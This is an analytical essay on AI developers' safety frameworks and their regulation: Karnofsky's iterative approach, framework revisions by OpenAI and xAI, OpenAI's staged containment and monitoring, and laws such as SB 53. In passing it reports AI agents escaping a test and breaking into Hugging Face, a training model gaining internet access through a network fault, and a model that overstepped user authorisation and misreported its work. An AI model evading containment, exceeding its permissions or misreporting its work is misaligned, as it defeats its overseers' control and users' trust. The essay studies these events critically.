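Stelling and colleagues' scores assume that developers should aim for the standards of aviation or nuclear power. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued for a different model. (Holden Karnofsky was then at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He is married to Anthropic's president and soon afterwards joined the company.)

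Karnofsky starts from the premise that older industries face narrower questions than AI developers do. Nuclear assessors study accidents that damage the reactor core, and drug regulators look at effects they define in advance. AI might contribute to many harms, some of them speculative, and the evidence that would settle the arguments may not exist until dangerous systems have been built. Risk management for AI could therefore take decades to mature. Some people conclude that AI development should wait until then, and others that regulation should. Karnofsky finds neither option attractive because the wait could be so long.

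He proposes developing rules the way software companies develop products, by publishing a rough first version, trying it and fixing what goes wrong. The if-then commitments in safety frameworks are such a first version. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them, instead of complaining that the framework lacks rigour.

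Developers' record since 2024 is poor on both of these tests. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when much of the text still dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A revision every 16 months is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

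The revisions did not always answer open questions either. OpenAI's first version assigned staff to look for new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the December 2025 scoring. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave full treatment only to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that a risk had to meet all five conditions. Under deep uncertainty, the measurability condition matters most because it moves the least understood dangers to a lower tier. OpenAI put models that act alone for long periods and models that undermine safeguards in that tier for further research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did both.

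The 2025 rules also left a gap during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capabilities, but required them during development, regardless of release plans, only for a model with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical only in August 2026, the month after agents had escaped from a test.

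Other companies made their promises vaguer when they revised their policies. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Its February draft had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests in July, and the final version in August had none. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but xAI published no explanation that rules this out. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that doubled the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and no longer names the councils that review dangerous capabilities. Anthropic at least gave detailed public reasons when it dropped its pledge to pause.

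The response to the breach gives Karnofsky's argument some support, because OpenAI acted faster than any regulator could have rewritten detailed rules. It tightened its isolation and extended its monitoring within a month of discovering that its agents were responsible, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Help Net Security. Britain took four years to turn the lessons of Piper Alpha into law.

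But the feedback came from an attack on another company. A software firm can reasonably learn from failures because each one does little harm and the firm bears much of it. The first failure of a safeguard against biological weapons might kill many people who never agreed to the risk.

His approach seems right for thresholds and tests, where nobody knows the best answer and a rough rule is better than none. It is a weak justification for gaps in governance, because developers could have known without repeated trial and error that someone must have the authority to stop a test, and that a company should explain why it has weakened a promise.

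### OpenAI's staged reviews

Current practice is well ahead of the documents that Stelling and colleagues scored. The most detailed public account is OpenAI's, from 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by customers, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The safeguards change as the model gains access:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
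|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Wider internet access, company messages and code | The model's own behaviour, limits built into the systems around it, and live monitoring |
| Use by customers | Customers' files and computers | The model's own behaviour and limits built into the systems around it |

During training, OpenAI does not yet know whether a model will behave well, so it sensibly assumes that the model might not. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from, so that the containment is tested against models as capable as the ones it has to hold.

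OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous run should therefore end about an hour after the first sign of trouble, compared with the three days that the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

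Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and that the stricter standards significantly delayed research. These safeguards can also fail. On 20 September a model in training exploited a fault in the network settings to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

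OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the judgements made at each stage, with oversight from the board's committee. Stelling and colleagues would rightly mark this wording down, because a reader cannot tell which decisions someone outside the project has to see.

The best evidence that the reviews can stop a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off in which a model that never oversteps may also give up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models, so OpenAI held back a product that was better in a way customers would notice, which costs more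 than holding back a bad one.

But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the Preparedness Framework. Its thresholds cover capabilities such as hacking, whereas this model failed because of how it behaved. Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard the model missed, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell, or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard to its next model when a rival is about to release a better one.

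### What the law now requires

Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Three sets of rules now refer to them or require them.

| Rules | What they require | Status in November 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework for finding, judging and reducing severe risks, with a safety margin | The Act's duties began in August 2025; the EU has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
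| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework, which must cover models used only inside the company, and give reasons for important changes | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish a similar framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

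The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code's safety margin is a useful idea under deep uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it has to allow for tests that underestimate a model, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around.

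SB 53's rule on changes to frameworks addresses one of the worst faults in developers' record. If xAI weakened its framework today, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

However, a $1 million fine would hardly influence Larch's decision, because it expected to earn $200 million from one release. The law also punishes a company for breaking its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A court would struggle to find that Larch had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, but it could find that Larch had broken a promise that fewer than 1 in 10 skilled attackers would get past them.

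Companies have also begun to publish separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had published a compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents make it easier for regulators to find what they need, but may leave the most ambitious promises in the documents that are harder to enforce.

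A legal document can describe a danger accurately without preventing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls. A model did this at OpenAI less than two months after the company published the definition.
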